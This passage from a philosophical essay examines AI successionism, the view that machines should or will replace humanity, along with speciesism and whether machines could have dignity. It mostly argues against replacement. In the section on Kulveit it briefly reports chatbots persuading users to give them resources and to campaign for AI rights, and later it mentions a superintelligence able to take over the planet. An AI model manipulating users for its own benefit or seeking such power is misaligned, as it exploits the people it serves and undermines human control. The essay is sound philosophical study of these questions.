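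Roden argues that because people are already developing technology that might produce posthumans, they have a duty to work out what posthumans would be like, but that they could do this properly only by making or becoming posthumans. The difficulty seems real, but it gives nobody a reason to make or become one. People can reasonably choose not to find out whether something is dangerous when the only way to test it would expose everyone to the danger.

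Negarestani thinks Roden's argument requires more knowledge than Roden claims to have. According to Le, Negarestani objects in *Intelligence and Spirit* that people who describe a wholly alien superintelligence still assume that it has goals and that it judges and revises its values. It would need self-knowledge to do those things, and Negarestani thinks self-knowledge requires a shared language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had already given the most careful argument of this kind.

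### Davidson on minds nobody could interpret

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson asked whether there could be a language we could never translate. Imagine a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. It starts to rain and a woman says a word. The linguist guesses that it means "rain", but only by assuming that the woman has noticed the rain. If the woman might believe anything, her word might mean anything. The linguist can't discover what the woman means without assuming something about what she believes, or the other way round. To get started, the linguist has to assume that the woman is right about most ordinary things, which Davidson called the principle of charity.

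If the linguist tried for years and no such interpretation worked, she would have no evidence that the sounds were a language. Davidson concluded that the idea of a language that no one could interpret makes no sense. He also held that a creature without language has no beliefs, so his conclusion applies to minds too. He admitted that making translatability the test of a language would look like a decree if he gave no argument, so he defended it by examining how interpretation works.

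Davidson's argument shows that if an engineer says a machine is thinking thoughts that nobody could ever interpret, he has given us no grounds to call it a mind. It is less clear that the machine therefore isn't a mind. That conclusion requires the further assumption that we could recognise any mind, which a posthumanist can fairly call a human-centred standard.

Roden can accept most of this, because his main claim is that we can't assess posthumans *in advance*. A linguist can't say what speakers believe before she has met them either, and Davidson never suggested that she could. Roden and Davidson disagree only about whether there might be a mind we could never interpret. Roden could say that we would recognise a posthuman by what it did, such as repairing itself and defending its power supply, but wasps repair and defend their nests, and few people would credit them with values of their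 own on that evidence. Roden's argument is a good reason to expect surprises from any mind our technology produces, but we also have good reason, from Davidson, to ask for evidence before we say that it has produced one.

### Mind children and worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose picture of a surgeon copying a brain troubled Hayles, gave the succession view its most appealing image in *Mind Children* (1988), that of future machines as our children. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him calling them "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec thought that we should give these children every advantage and bow out when we had nothing more to contribute. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of present hopes that technology will free the mind from the body.

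Moravec's image of inheritance makes succession by machines sound more like ordinary family life than it is. Parents who leave a house to their children would have died anyway, and they know that the children can enjoy living in it. Most people also hope to leave the world to human children, who would lose their inheritance under Moravec's proposal.

The philosopher Derek Shiller has an argument that does without the family. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he reasons roughly as follows:

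1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. We will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
3. We could therefore create creatures whose lives would be much better than human lives.
4. The planet's resources are limited, so the more of them humans use, the fewer there are for these creatures.

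Conclusion: we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Most people accept something like the first premise when they pay for flood defences that will protect people not yet born. Shiller's future generations differ only in being of another kind. He does not have to say that humans are wicked or worthless, because human lives could be very good and the lives of these future generations could still be better.

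Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, bases his argument on what he expects to happen. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that no government speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable, and that we can choose whether to see the successors as our offspring and be proud of them. People who augment themselves, however, have not been replaced in Shiller's sense.

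Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It should be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. He told the magazine *Wired* that, if anything, he wanted AI progress to slow down so that people could get the direction right. His position differs a good deal from Land's, because he thinks that some successors would be much worse than others and that people still have time to choose.

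### From better minds to a right to replace us

Sutton's four steps might show that succession will happen, but they don't show that it would be good. Everyone will die, but it doesn't follow that doctors should hasten death. People can also change the situation his first step describes, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. And if succession is inevitable, there is little need to persuade people to bring it about. Sutton could say that he is only advising us how to feel, but how we should feel depends on what the successors are like, and we can infer little about that from their intelligence.

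In particular, it doesn't show whether they would feel anything. Bostrom has warned of a society full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Shiller avoids this by assuming that we can choose the creatures' psychological traits. But nobody knows how to ensure that the creatures are conscious, or how to check afterwards.

A successionist can reply that even if the successors might feel nothing, a small chance that they can feel may be enough to justify replacing humanity. Suppose their future would be worth *k* times as much as a future with humans if they can feel, and nothing if they can't. If the probability that they can feel is *p*, replacing humanity has the higher expected value whenever *pk* > 1. If *k* is 1,000, for example, a one per cent chance gives replacement ten times the expected value of a future with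 humans.

But the machines might also suffer. If *q* is the probability that their lives would be as bad as they could have been good, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*k* > 1, which no value of *k* can satisfy when *p* and *q* are equal. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If the future lasts a million years, spending a century finding out whether the machines can feel would take a ten-thousandth of that time. Humans could also share resources with the machines, which is why Shiller needs his fourth premise. Limited resources show at most that there should be fewer humans, unless the resources each remaining human uses would always produce more value elsewhere than that person's life does.

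Neither Land's view nor Roden's supports Shiller's argument here. If nobody steers the process, as Land believes, nobody will choose the successors' traits. If Roden is right that we can't assess posthuman minds in advance, we can't know that their lives would be better than ours. Anyone who uses Land to show that replacement is coming and Shiller to show that it will be good is relying on incompatible assumptions about who is in control.

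Even if we knew that the successors' lives would be better, they would not be entitled to replace us against our will, just as a family who would enjoy your house more than you do may not move in while you object. Shiller's reference to a small cost suggests that he has something gentler in mind than killing, such as people having no more children. This would not wrong the children who were never born, and likewise we would not wrong artificial creatures by never making them. But living people would have to give up having children and grandchildren, which for many of them is not a small sacrifice.

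Many would also refuse. A few thousand people who went on having children could keep the species going, so anyone determined to engineer its extinction would have to stop them. Kulveit says the main ways to do this are force and trickery. People who objected to succession could not reverse it at a later election. That makes it different from taxing objectors to pay for flood defences, which a successionist might cite as a case where governments already impose burdens for the sake of future people. A taxpayer keeps her vote and can try to repeal the tax. Sutton seems to see the difficulty, since he agreed in the interview that it matters whether people accept the change voluntarily. If he means it, one community could hand its affairs to machines and another could decline, which is much less than succession. None of this depends on the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that people may simply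 side with their own species.

Some successionists would settle for a weaker claim. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, an essay about the ideology, agrees that nobody should fill the universe with whatever maximises a single quantity, such as complexity. The commenter would be happy to see a forest better than any now on earth replace some poorer ones, but not all of them, because variety has value too. That seems right about forests, and the same reasoning applied to minds supports making some new ones and keeping the old ones.

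### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who thinks the succession view is false and dangerous, has tried to explain why people would come to believe it. Many people who build AI think of themselves as good but have heard that AI might kill everyone, and holding both thoughts is uncomfortable. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and struggle to reconcile the danger with a lifelong belief that technology makes things better. The succession view relieves all of this because it casts the builder as a hero and the outcome as good. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining existing ideas, such as guilt about the environment or the campaign against racism, until they find a version of the view that spreads easily. He adds that chatbots may spread it too, since those that claim to be conscious can win people's protection.

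Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't refute it. A woman may believe that her son is innocent because she couldn't bear the alternative, and he may still be innocent. Successionists can also explain their opponents' belief this way, since people who dread becoming obsolete have a motive to believe that nothing could replace them. The obstruction claim explains the denial that machines think in much the same way. Kulveit mostly accepts that explaining why people believe in successionism doesn't refute it. He says he is setting aside whether the view is true, and he keeps his arguments against it for an appendix.

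His explanation would matter more if there were evidence for it. He quotes a number of successionists but doesn't measure how common the view is or what its holders feel. His prediction that the pressure grows the closer people are to building advanced AI could be tested, though. If a survey found that engineers took up the view soon after joining an AI company, and that the most anxious took it up first, we would have some reason to discount their confidence. We would still have to answer Shiller's argument, because anxiety among people who accept it doesn't affect whether its premises are true.

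In the appendix, Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the likely kinds of succession are good. This is fair to some of them, but not to Faggella, who insists that most successors would be unworthy. Kulveit's point about persuasion does apply to Faggella. Some versions of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and nobody thinks this shows progress in moral philosophy. Faggella's worthy successor is one that you would gladly put in charge, but a sufficiently persuasive machine could make you glad to do that without being worthy.

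## Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

If a successionist asks people why they refuse to make way for better minds and they reply "because we're human", they can sound like an employer who hires white applicants because they are white. Critics call this kind of preference *speciesism*, a word the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Peter Singer made famous. Singer made the charge on behalf of animals, but it applies equally to any artificial mind that has interests.

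### Singer's argument from equality

Singer (1989), in *All Animals Are Equal*, retells an old joke against feminists. After Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor wrote an anonymous satire claiming that her arguments worked just as well for dogs and horses, and so must be unsound. Singer sees nothing absurd in extending equality to animals, provided we are clear about what equality is. He argues roughly as follows:

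1. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so "all humans are equal" can't be a description. It is a demand to give the like interests of every person the same weight.
2. A being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented, but a stone has no interest in staying where it is.
3. A being's species is as irrelevant to the weight of its interests as a person's race or sex.

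Conclusion: people who discount an animal's interests because it isn't human are prejudiced in the way that racists are.

The first step in Singer's argument is very strong. If we opposed racism only because the races are equally able, we would have no reply to someone who wanted to put people with an IQ above 100 first. Singer also doesn't ask for identical treatment, since a pig has no use for a vote. He asks whether a scientist who experiments on an animal would do the same to an orphaned human infant who was no more aware of what was happening. If not, Singer says, the scientist is discriminating by species.

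The third step is harder to establish. The capacity to suffer determines which beings have interests, but someone could agree that a mouse's pain matters and still think a child's matters more. Singer would ask why it matters more, and would say that "she's human" is no better an answer than "she's white". So his argument depends on whether those two answers are alike.

### Important to whom

Bernard Williams denied that favouring humans is a prejudice, in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, three years after his death. He separates two complaints about favouring humans. One is that it unjustifiably claims that humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. The other is that it gives no reason for the preference.

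Renaissance humanists thought that humans were important in the scheme of things. In a way Luther did too, because he considered man wretched but thought that his wretchedness was of the greatest concern to God. Williams adds that people who call humanity a speck in a vast universe are using the same scale and giving humanity a very low score. He thinks no such scale exists. Humans are more important *to us*, and people who favour humans need not claim more than that.

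Favouring humans out of loyalty is different from claiming that humans are superior. A mother who goes to all her daughter's football matches needn't think the girl is the best player, and she expects the goalkeeper's mother to watch the goalkeeper. If she believed her daughter was the most important child on the pitch, she would have to think the other mother was watching the wrong girl. Similarly, someone who favours humans out of loyalty can understand why an alien would rescue another alien first, whereas someone who thinks humans rank highest has to say the alien made a mistake.

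Williams observes that racists have rarely treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason for treating someone worse. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and served to protect the racist system. "It's a human being" does work as a reason without any further claim about intelligence or morality. For example, a fire crew that hears there are people in a burning building doesn't ask how intelligent they are.

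Williams doesn't think that extra reasons for favouring humans would help. Humans have literature and advanced technology, but it is hard to see how these bear on whether people may eat pigs. Anyone who answers that it is simply better for literature to flourish has gone back to ranking creatures from the universe's point of view. Insects might also rank high from that point of view, since Williams considers their diversity as amazing as anything in evolution.

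He then asks Singer the same question. Singer thinks killing a person, meaning a self-aware being, is more serious than killing an animal that isn't self-aware. If self-awareness counts because we value it, then being human can count for the same reason, since we value that as well. If it counts because the universe is better for containing it, Singer too is relying on a scale of value that doesn't exist.

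The bioethicist Julian Savulescu has replied that people can believe pain is bad without believing in any cosmic order. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against him. Savulescu is right that "pain is bad, whoever feels it" doesn't depend on a cosmic order, but neither does "it's a human being", and Grau points out that this gives the two judgements equal standing. Even if some reasons hold whatever anyone cares about, he adds, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity.

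Williams also attacks the idea that we should correct our biases by adopting the view of an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. He says anyone who really took it all in would find it unbearable and would want to destroy the planet to make it stop. Singer objected that his own observer would take in happiness as well. Grau replies with the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha says he would not build a happy world on the torture of one child, and suggests that no amount of pleasure would console a sane observer for so much pain.

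This seems the weakest part of Williams's case. A hospital manager allocating a scarce drug can give every patient's pain equal weight without feeling it, and she would probably decide worse if she felt it.

### Aliens who know better

Williams ends by imagining aliens who visit Earth. In the first version, they are kind but disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live closely with us. In the second, they look quite pleasant and are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running a peaceful society. Experience has taught them that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs.

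Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and Williams thinks they would appeal to an ethical idea people already have, loyalty to their species. People seldom state this loyalty, because no other creature on earth can appeal to *its* species in reply. The collaborators would appeal to principles that any reasonable being could share. Williams allows that such principles might support only a non-aggression pact, with each side keeping its distance.

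But suppose the aliens conclude, after careful and fair-minded study, that we will never improve, and that this part of the universe would be better without us. People who have rejected every preference for humans may be reluctant to go along with this, but Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. He says the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

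A resister can admit that the aliens are cleverer, kinder and better at government than we are, and refuse only to let them decide humanity's future. Like the aquarium keeper who saves the child, she gives humans priority without claiming that they rank highest. Williams does think that humans stand apart from the other animals on earth. He says that only humans use highly articulated languages, and he sees a "sharp and spectacular behavioural gap" between them and other primates. But he denies that such differences justify favouring humans. Parents often overrate the children they love, and Williams leaves open whether people can in practice keep loyalty to humans separate from a belief in human superiority.

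Williams's example of the aliens is less decisive than it looks, because more than species is at stake. If human experts offered to remove a village's troublesome customs and then the villagers themselves, the villagers could resist without any loyalty to their species. And if wise humans decided to remove a harmless alien people, many of us would side with the aliens. In both cases the obvious objection is that the victims haven't agreed. A moral philosopher who believes in universal principles can make the same objection to Williams's aliens, on a principle that would protect the aliens too.

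Savulescu suggested that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau fairly calls that a change of subject, but consent, unlike self-interest, is a moral reason. Williams's question is therefore mainly a problem for those who think that whatever has the best results overall is right.

### Whether the same loyalty would defend racism

In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer accepts that we should side with a fair and well-informed judge who found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. He thinks it far-fetched that such a judge would ever find this. If one did, though, he says we should ignore the instinct to say "my tribe, right or wrong" and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

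He puts species on the same list as country, race and religion, and this is the main difficulty for Williams. A landlord who lets flats only to white tenants might say that he doesn't think white people are better than anyone else, but that they matter more to him. He hasn't claimed anything false about anyone's abilities, so we can't accuse him of the bad reasons Williams found in most racists. If loyalty to a group is enough to justify favouring its members, the landlord seems to have a defence.

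Williams could say that few racists have been like the landlord. Grau stresses that Williams was describing how these prejudices have in fact worked, not claiming that they had to work that way. This reading is fair to Williams, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the landlord.

He could also point out that the rejected tenants can demand a justification. Williams thought that a white man who asks only how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because "they" can speak for themselves. Animals can't, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. This identifies something wrong with the landlord's attitude, but it gives a lot of weight to the ability to speak for oneself, which babies lack and an artificial mind might have.

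The best answer open to Williams is that loyalty is one reason among others, and that those other reasons limit what people may do out of loyalty. He knew that lies and violence go with group loyalties, and he accepted that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. A mother may feed her own daughter first, but she may not take another child's dinner to do it. The landlord exceeds these limits because he uses his control over housing to deny other citizens an equal place in the town.

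This answer supports a much weaker priority for humans than most people practise. It allows the aquarium keeper to save the child before the octopus, but it would be hard to use it to justify keeping pigs in cramped crates to make bacon cheaper. Grau, who defends Williams throughout, finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing", and he doesn't try to say how much being human should count.

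### Persons, and those who might have been

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that most people are speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford University blog's report of one of his lectures, gives his example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people give special weight to persons, whatever their species. *Slandering Speciesism* uses the crowd in the *Star Wars* cantina to make a related point, that people have thought being human is enough for our moral status but never that it is necessary. It also argues that the popularity of speciesism entitles us to presume it is true. This is a poor argument because many popular beliefs have supported cruelty.

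If only persons have the higher status, people with the most severe intellectual disabilities may not have it. This is a worry if all human lives have equal value, but Singer argues in *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) that they do not. He says we should adopt a graduated view of moral status that covers both humans and animals. Most people would find that very hard to accept.

Kagan's alternative, *modal personism*, gives special weight to persons and to beings that could have been persons. A woman whose brain was damaged at birth might understand no more than a dog does, but she could have been a person and the dog could not. Kagan isn't confident that this view can be adequately defended, though it does capture the thought that something terrible happened to the woman and not to the dog. But a misfortune usually gives someone a claim to help, and it is less clear why it should raise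 the woman's moral status, since people who lose the chance to become something aren't usually treated as if they had become it.

It is also hard to say who could have been a person. Jeff McMahan argues in *On ‘Modal Personism’* that, on one plausible account of our identity, the view would cover far fewer beings than Kagan hopes. If someone's condition is genetic, for instance, one might doubt whether a child without it would have been the same individual. McMahan adds that if the view also covered beings that could still become persons, it would have implausible implications for abortion and for some animals. A treatment that could turn a puppy into a person would seem to raise the status of every dog. Singer instead objects in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan misconstrues both his argument against speciesism and his principle of equal consideration.

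### An artificial person in the flood

Suppose the flooding aquarium also houses an artificial person, running on a single computer with no back-up. The keeper can carry out either the computer or the child.

On Singer's view, she first has to know whether the machine can suffer or enjoy anything. If it can't, it has no interests, however well it reasons. If it can, its interests count as much as the child's similar interests, and on his graduated view of the value of life, its life might even be worth more. Kagan would treat the machine as he treats Superman, so the fact that it is artificial would give her no reason to prefer the child.

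Software poses a particular problem for modal personism because programmers can alter it so easily. Almost any chatbot could have been a person if its developers could have made it one, provided it would still have been the same chatbot. Kagan can avoid most of this problem because he holds that what a being might have been can only raise a status it already has, and a chatbot that feels nothing would have no status to raise.

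Williams would allow the keeper to save the child because the child is human. But the artificial person could ask her to justify this, and Williams said of his aliens that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them had "seriously underestimated the problem", so his comparison with animals wouldn't help her. She could still appeal to loyalty when she can't save everyone, as she might in saving her own son before a stranger. But loyalty wouldn't justify owning the artificial person or making it work for nothing, because even a stranger has a claim not to be treated that way.

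Loyalty to humanity might not exclude machines. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and argues that species can't be what matters because we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter, since our everyday idea of a human being would cover the silicon people too. If that is right, the everyday idea might also cover an artificial person who had grown up in a family and shared its jokes and quarrels, though Grau doesn't say so. It would be much less likely to cover a system that ran as ten thousand copies and had never lived with anyone.

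Unlike Williams's aliens, who arrive uninvited, artificial persons will exist only if people choose to make them. Their makers may owe them something, as parents owe something to their children, and should expect them to have loyalties. If artificial persons favoured one another over us, a human who defends her own preference for humans as loyalty could not call theirs a prejudice. She could only insist that it have the same limits as hers.

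## What human dignity requires, and whether only humans have it

People often use the word *dignity* for whatever it is about strangers that we have to respect, even if we may rescue our own children first. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Dignity can be a moral status, the right to a basic level of respect that nobody can lose, or a quality, the nobility or excellence that some people show more of than others. A drunk who swears at a nurse has little dignity in the second sense but as much as anyone in the first, so the nurse still owes him proper care.

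People who think everyone has the first kind of dignity disagree about where it comes from. Immanuel Kant based it on reason, the Catholic Church bases it on being human, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based it on relations between people who each lead a life of their own. Whether a machine could have dignity depends on which of these views is right.

### Kant on price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that everything has either a price, meaning that something equivalent could replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing could. If a taxi firm loses a car in a crash, it can make up for the loss by buying another. If the driver dies, hiring a better one may give passengers a smoother ride, but it doesn't make up for the driver's death.

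Kant thought people have dignity because they are autonomous, by which he meant they can recognise a moral law and act on it because it is right. His example is a shopkeeper who never overcharges, even when the customer is a child. If she does this only because honesty is good for business, she isn't acting morally, although she is capable of doing so.

Kant did not restrict dignity to humans, because he said that autonomy gives the same dignity to every rational nature. In his *Anthropology*, he imagined creatures on another planet who could think only aloud and so could keep no secrets. On his account, they would have dignity if they were autonomous. Animals lack dignity on this account because Kant believed that they lack reason. He thought people should be grateful to an old dog for its service, but he counted this as a duty to humanity, since people who are cruel to animals lose feelings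 that help them to treat one another well.

It is harder to say whether a machine could have dignity. Kant scorned the idea that a being is free just because the causes of its actions lie inside it, since a turnspit also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. But he also thought that nobody could prove by observation that human beings are free. He argued that people have to think of themselves as free whenever they deliberate, and that any being in this position counts as free for the purposes of morality. A machine that really had to think of itself as free when it deliberated would therefore have dignity, though an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a machine met this condition.

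Kant's account gives opponents of succession a strong argument. If humans have dignity, nobody can justify destroying them by pointing to the excellence of their successors, because that treats people as replaceable things. But the argument applies only to people who exist, so it doesn't rule out a succession in which everyone freely stops having children.

Kant's account, like Negarestani's, doesn't easily cover newborn babies or people with advanced dementia. Some Kantians reply that these people have a rational nature even when they can't use it, which is close to the Catholic view.

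### Dignity as a gift

Catholic writers call the dignity that everyone has "ontological", meaning that it depends on what someone is, not on what she does. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, bases this dignity on the belief that God made each human being in his own image and loves each one. On this view people can't earn or forfeit their dignity, so the bus driver has the same dignity as when she was driving. People's choices may still express it fully or obscure it.

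Many people who don't believe in God also think that being human is enough to have dignity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that all human beings are born equal in dignity, but doesn't give a reason. Leaving out the reason makes the declaration easier to accept, but doesn't help someone who asks whether another kind of being might have dignity.

The religious version does answer the question of whether only humans have dignity. It treats dignity as a gift, and a gift can have more than one recipient. The Commission quotes the psalm in which God has made humans "a little lower than the angels". The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that angels are in some respects more like God than humans are, because their minds are more perfect. Catholics have long believed in non-human minds superior to their own without concluding that humans have no dignity or should make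 way for angels.

The Commission gives animals a lower status. It asks people to treat them with care and respect, as living and sentient beings, but complains that some Western societies treat pets almost as persons.

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026) says that God directly creates the spiritual dimension of a person and that technology cannot reproduce it. This implies that engineers couldn't give a machine dignity, though it doesn't quite rule out a machine having it. Alan Turing argued in 1950 that God could presumably give a machine a soul if he wished, and that its engineers would then be usurping his power no more than parents do when they have a child. A Catholic can answer that God has given no sign of doing so. But it is unclear what the sign would be, since Catholics recognise human dignity by seeing that someone is human, without first looking for a soul.

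### Habermas and the people who chose your genes

In *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation 2003), Habermas considers genetic engineering that lets parents choose some of their child's traits before birth. If parents who want a violinist send their daughter to lessons, she can argue with them and give up the violin, but if they chose her genes for that purpose, she can't reverse a decision that took effect before she could object. Habermas fears that such a daughter might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He makes an exception for preventing serious illness, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

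For Habermas, dignity is a standing that people have in relation to one another, rather than a property each has alone, like blue eyes. They have it when each can demand reasons from the others and no one has settled in advance who another will be. A non-human could have this standing if it could take part in such relations. The bus driver can no longer demand reasons, so Habermas has to say that people owe her respect as a member of their community, a less secure basis than Kant's followers or the Church would offer.

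Bostrom replies that the daughter would have as much choice over her life as if chance had picked her genes, and perhaps more, because good health and a wide range of talents tend to add more options than they remove. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a child might one day feel programmed by her parents. He recalls that people in the 1970s predicted psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, a prediction that proved entirely false.

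The Mozart example works well against anyone who objects to every deliberate influence before birth. The comparison with in vitro fertilisation is weaker, because those parents wanted a child but did not choose what sort. Bostrom also misses part of Habermas's worry, which concerns the daughter's relation to her parents more than the number of paths open to her. Parents who shape her before birth, unlike chance, have plans for her and can be disappointed. Still, ordinary parents have plans and disappointments too, and most children manage to become their equals.

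An artificial person would be a far more extreme case than the violinist. Its developers would choose nearly all its dispositions and might be able to change them at any time. The German philosopher Hans Jonas had worried that genetic engineers would hold the living in bondage to the dead, and Bostrom answered that our descendants would have the technology to undo whatever we did to them. That answer works for people who control their own medicine, but not for a machine whose makers keep the only means of altering it. So on Habermas's account, an artificial person could have dignity, but it is doubtful whether anyone could create one without wronging it, at least unless its makers gave it some say in what happened to it afterwards.

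### What Leo XIV objects to

In 2026 Pope Leo XIV used the Catholic account against transhumanism and posthumanism. He did so in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, on artificial intelligence. The Holy See Press Office, in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), notes that he signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII defended workers in the industrial age. The relevant part of his argument goes roughly like this:

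1. Every human being has a dignity that comes from God and doesn't depend on ability.
2. Transhumanists and posthumanists treat humanity as something to be surpassed.
3. When people think of humanity in this way, they find it easier to call some lives less worthy.
4. Limits are more than defects to remove, because compassion grows where people are limited.

Conclusion: technology must never replace or surpass humanity.

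The second step is accurate about transhumanists, or at least about those who hope to become posthuman. According to Fernandez, Leo is answering people whose ultimate ideal is to overcome every limit. Leo describes posthumanism separately. In the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, the American theologian Ilia Delio criticises the encyclical and reports that Leo rejects the vision of a human-machine hybrid that crosses into "a new evolutionary stage".

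This doesn't describe critical posthumanists such as Herbrechter and Haraway, who question how people rank humans and separate them from other beings, but don't hope to surpass humanity. It fits some transhumanists and successionists much better.

The International Theological Commission defines posthumanism "in the strict sense" as a criticism of humanism that questions whether humans are distinctive, makes the boundary between humans and machines fluid and rejects the human-centredness of transhumanism. Haraway's position is recognisable in this definition. But the Commission also calls posthumanism a form of escapism that begins by radically devaluing the human, which is unfair to people whose main complaint is that humanists valued too few humans.

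Catholics and critical posthumanists agree about more than either side usually admits. Like Herbrechter, the Commission objects that transhumanism is still human-centred, and it adds that transhumanists are naive about progress. The Commission describes its own position as a "situated anthropocentrism", which keeps a unique and central place for humans but holds that human life makes no sense without other creatures. Braidotti could accept the point about other creatures, but the two sides disagree about whether humans have a unique and central place.

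### From "surpassed" to "less worthy"

Leo's third step could be a claim about logic or a prediction about how people will behave. The logical claim fails. A sprinter who loses her world record doesn't lose any rights, and nobody thinks she should. "Others can do more than she can" implies "she is worth less" only with the further premise that a person's worth depends on ability. If that were true, people would already differ in worth, and posthumans would only extend the ranking at the top. Leo rejects this premise, so he can't rely on it.

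The prediction is much more plausible. It is that people will confuse the two senses of dignity, and so will respect unenhanced people less as they admire the abilities of enhanced people. The history of eugenics gives it some support. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century because officials considered them unfit. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

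It might also happen again without any coercion. Suppose that nearly all parents in a town choose embryos that won't be deaf. Neighbours ask the few who have a deaf child why they didn't take the test. The council closes the school for deaf children because it has only six pupils. Nobody in the town has argued that deaf people are worth less, and most would be offended by the suggestion.

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025, adds a version of the worry that doesn't depend on genetic technology. It warns that people who treat human and artificial intelligence as the same sort of thing may come to value human beings for the tasks they can perform. A clerk whose employer already sees her as a way to process forms has good reason to fear a program that processes them faster.

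But it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the idea of surpassing humanity. Eugenicists ranked living people by health, class and race, and they needed no theory about a higher species to do it. Doctors try to overcome human limits, and a doctor who hopes to cure blindness doesn't usually think less of her blind patients. Bostrom condemns coercive eugenics too, and he blames governments that imposed one view of improvement on everyone. He wants individuals to decide for themselves, although the parents in the town did decide for themselves.

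Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether people become less willing to pay for disabled people's care as they grow more enthusiastic about enhancement. Until someone does this, Leo's third step is a reason to protect those most likely to suffer, for example by guaranteeing their schools and medical care, but not a strong reason to think that enhancement itself is wrong.

### Whether dignity can be shared

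The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears something similar. He bases equal dignity on an essential human quality that he calls Factor X, and warns that giving up the idea that humans have a unique moral status would lead us down "a very perilous path". Bostrom takes him to be worried that infants, disabled people or unenhanced people in general might lose some of their current status if enhanced people arrived.

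Bostrom replies that this assumes one group can gain moral recognition only if another loses it. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who aren't white, without taking it away from those who already had it. He thinks we could extend it in the same way to posthumans, and to beings of "flesh or silicon".

Bostrom's argument is right about dignity as a moral status, but it doesn't extend to power and resources. When a country frees its slaves, a farmer who never owned any keeps every right he had. But if ten thousand copies of an artificial person each had a vote in a town of five thousand people, the townspeople would lose control of the council, even if the copies treated them with perfect respect.

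His historical examples also all involve powerful people recognising others who had less power. If posthumans were much more capable than ordinary humans, the important question would be whether they recognised us. Bostrom argues that laws protect people even though their abilities differ widely. He points out that the tallest ninety per cent of the population could, in principle, gang up and enslave the shortest tenth, but don't. He also expects enhanced and unenhanced people to overlap, with no sharp line between them.

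But tall people aren't much more powerful than short people, and most of them have short relatives. Bostrom accepts that the argument has limits. He separately discusses a being, such as a superintelligent machine, that could take over the planet alone or with a few others. He says anyone who created one would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. That is sensible, but it means ordinary humans' dignity would be safe only if the being's creators succeeded.

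### Which limits are worth keeping

Leo's fourth step, the argument from human limits, is the part of the encyclical that even Delio thinks is exactly right. The argument, in its simplest form, is that people learn compassion by being weak themselves and caring for others who are weak. But good can come from a limit without giving anyone a reason to preserve it. A man who nurses his wife after a stroke may become more patient than he was before, though he would surely still wish she had never had the stroke.

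Fernandez says that gratitude for modern medical care is "beyond question". The Commission denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities, but says that a disability can be part of who someone is, and an opportunity for wisdom and beauty. It calls this a very delicate subject, and it is, because a disabled person may love her life and still want a treatment.

A better version of the argument starts from limits that do people no harm. Everyone begins life dependent on others. The Commission says that a child's dependence on love makes her later autonomy possible. It would be odd to call this dependence a defect that technology should fix. Friendship seems to need limits too. An hour with a friend means something partly because the friend could have spent it with someone else. A person who could be everywhere at once and needed nobody would lose something valuable.

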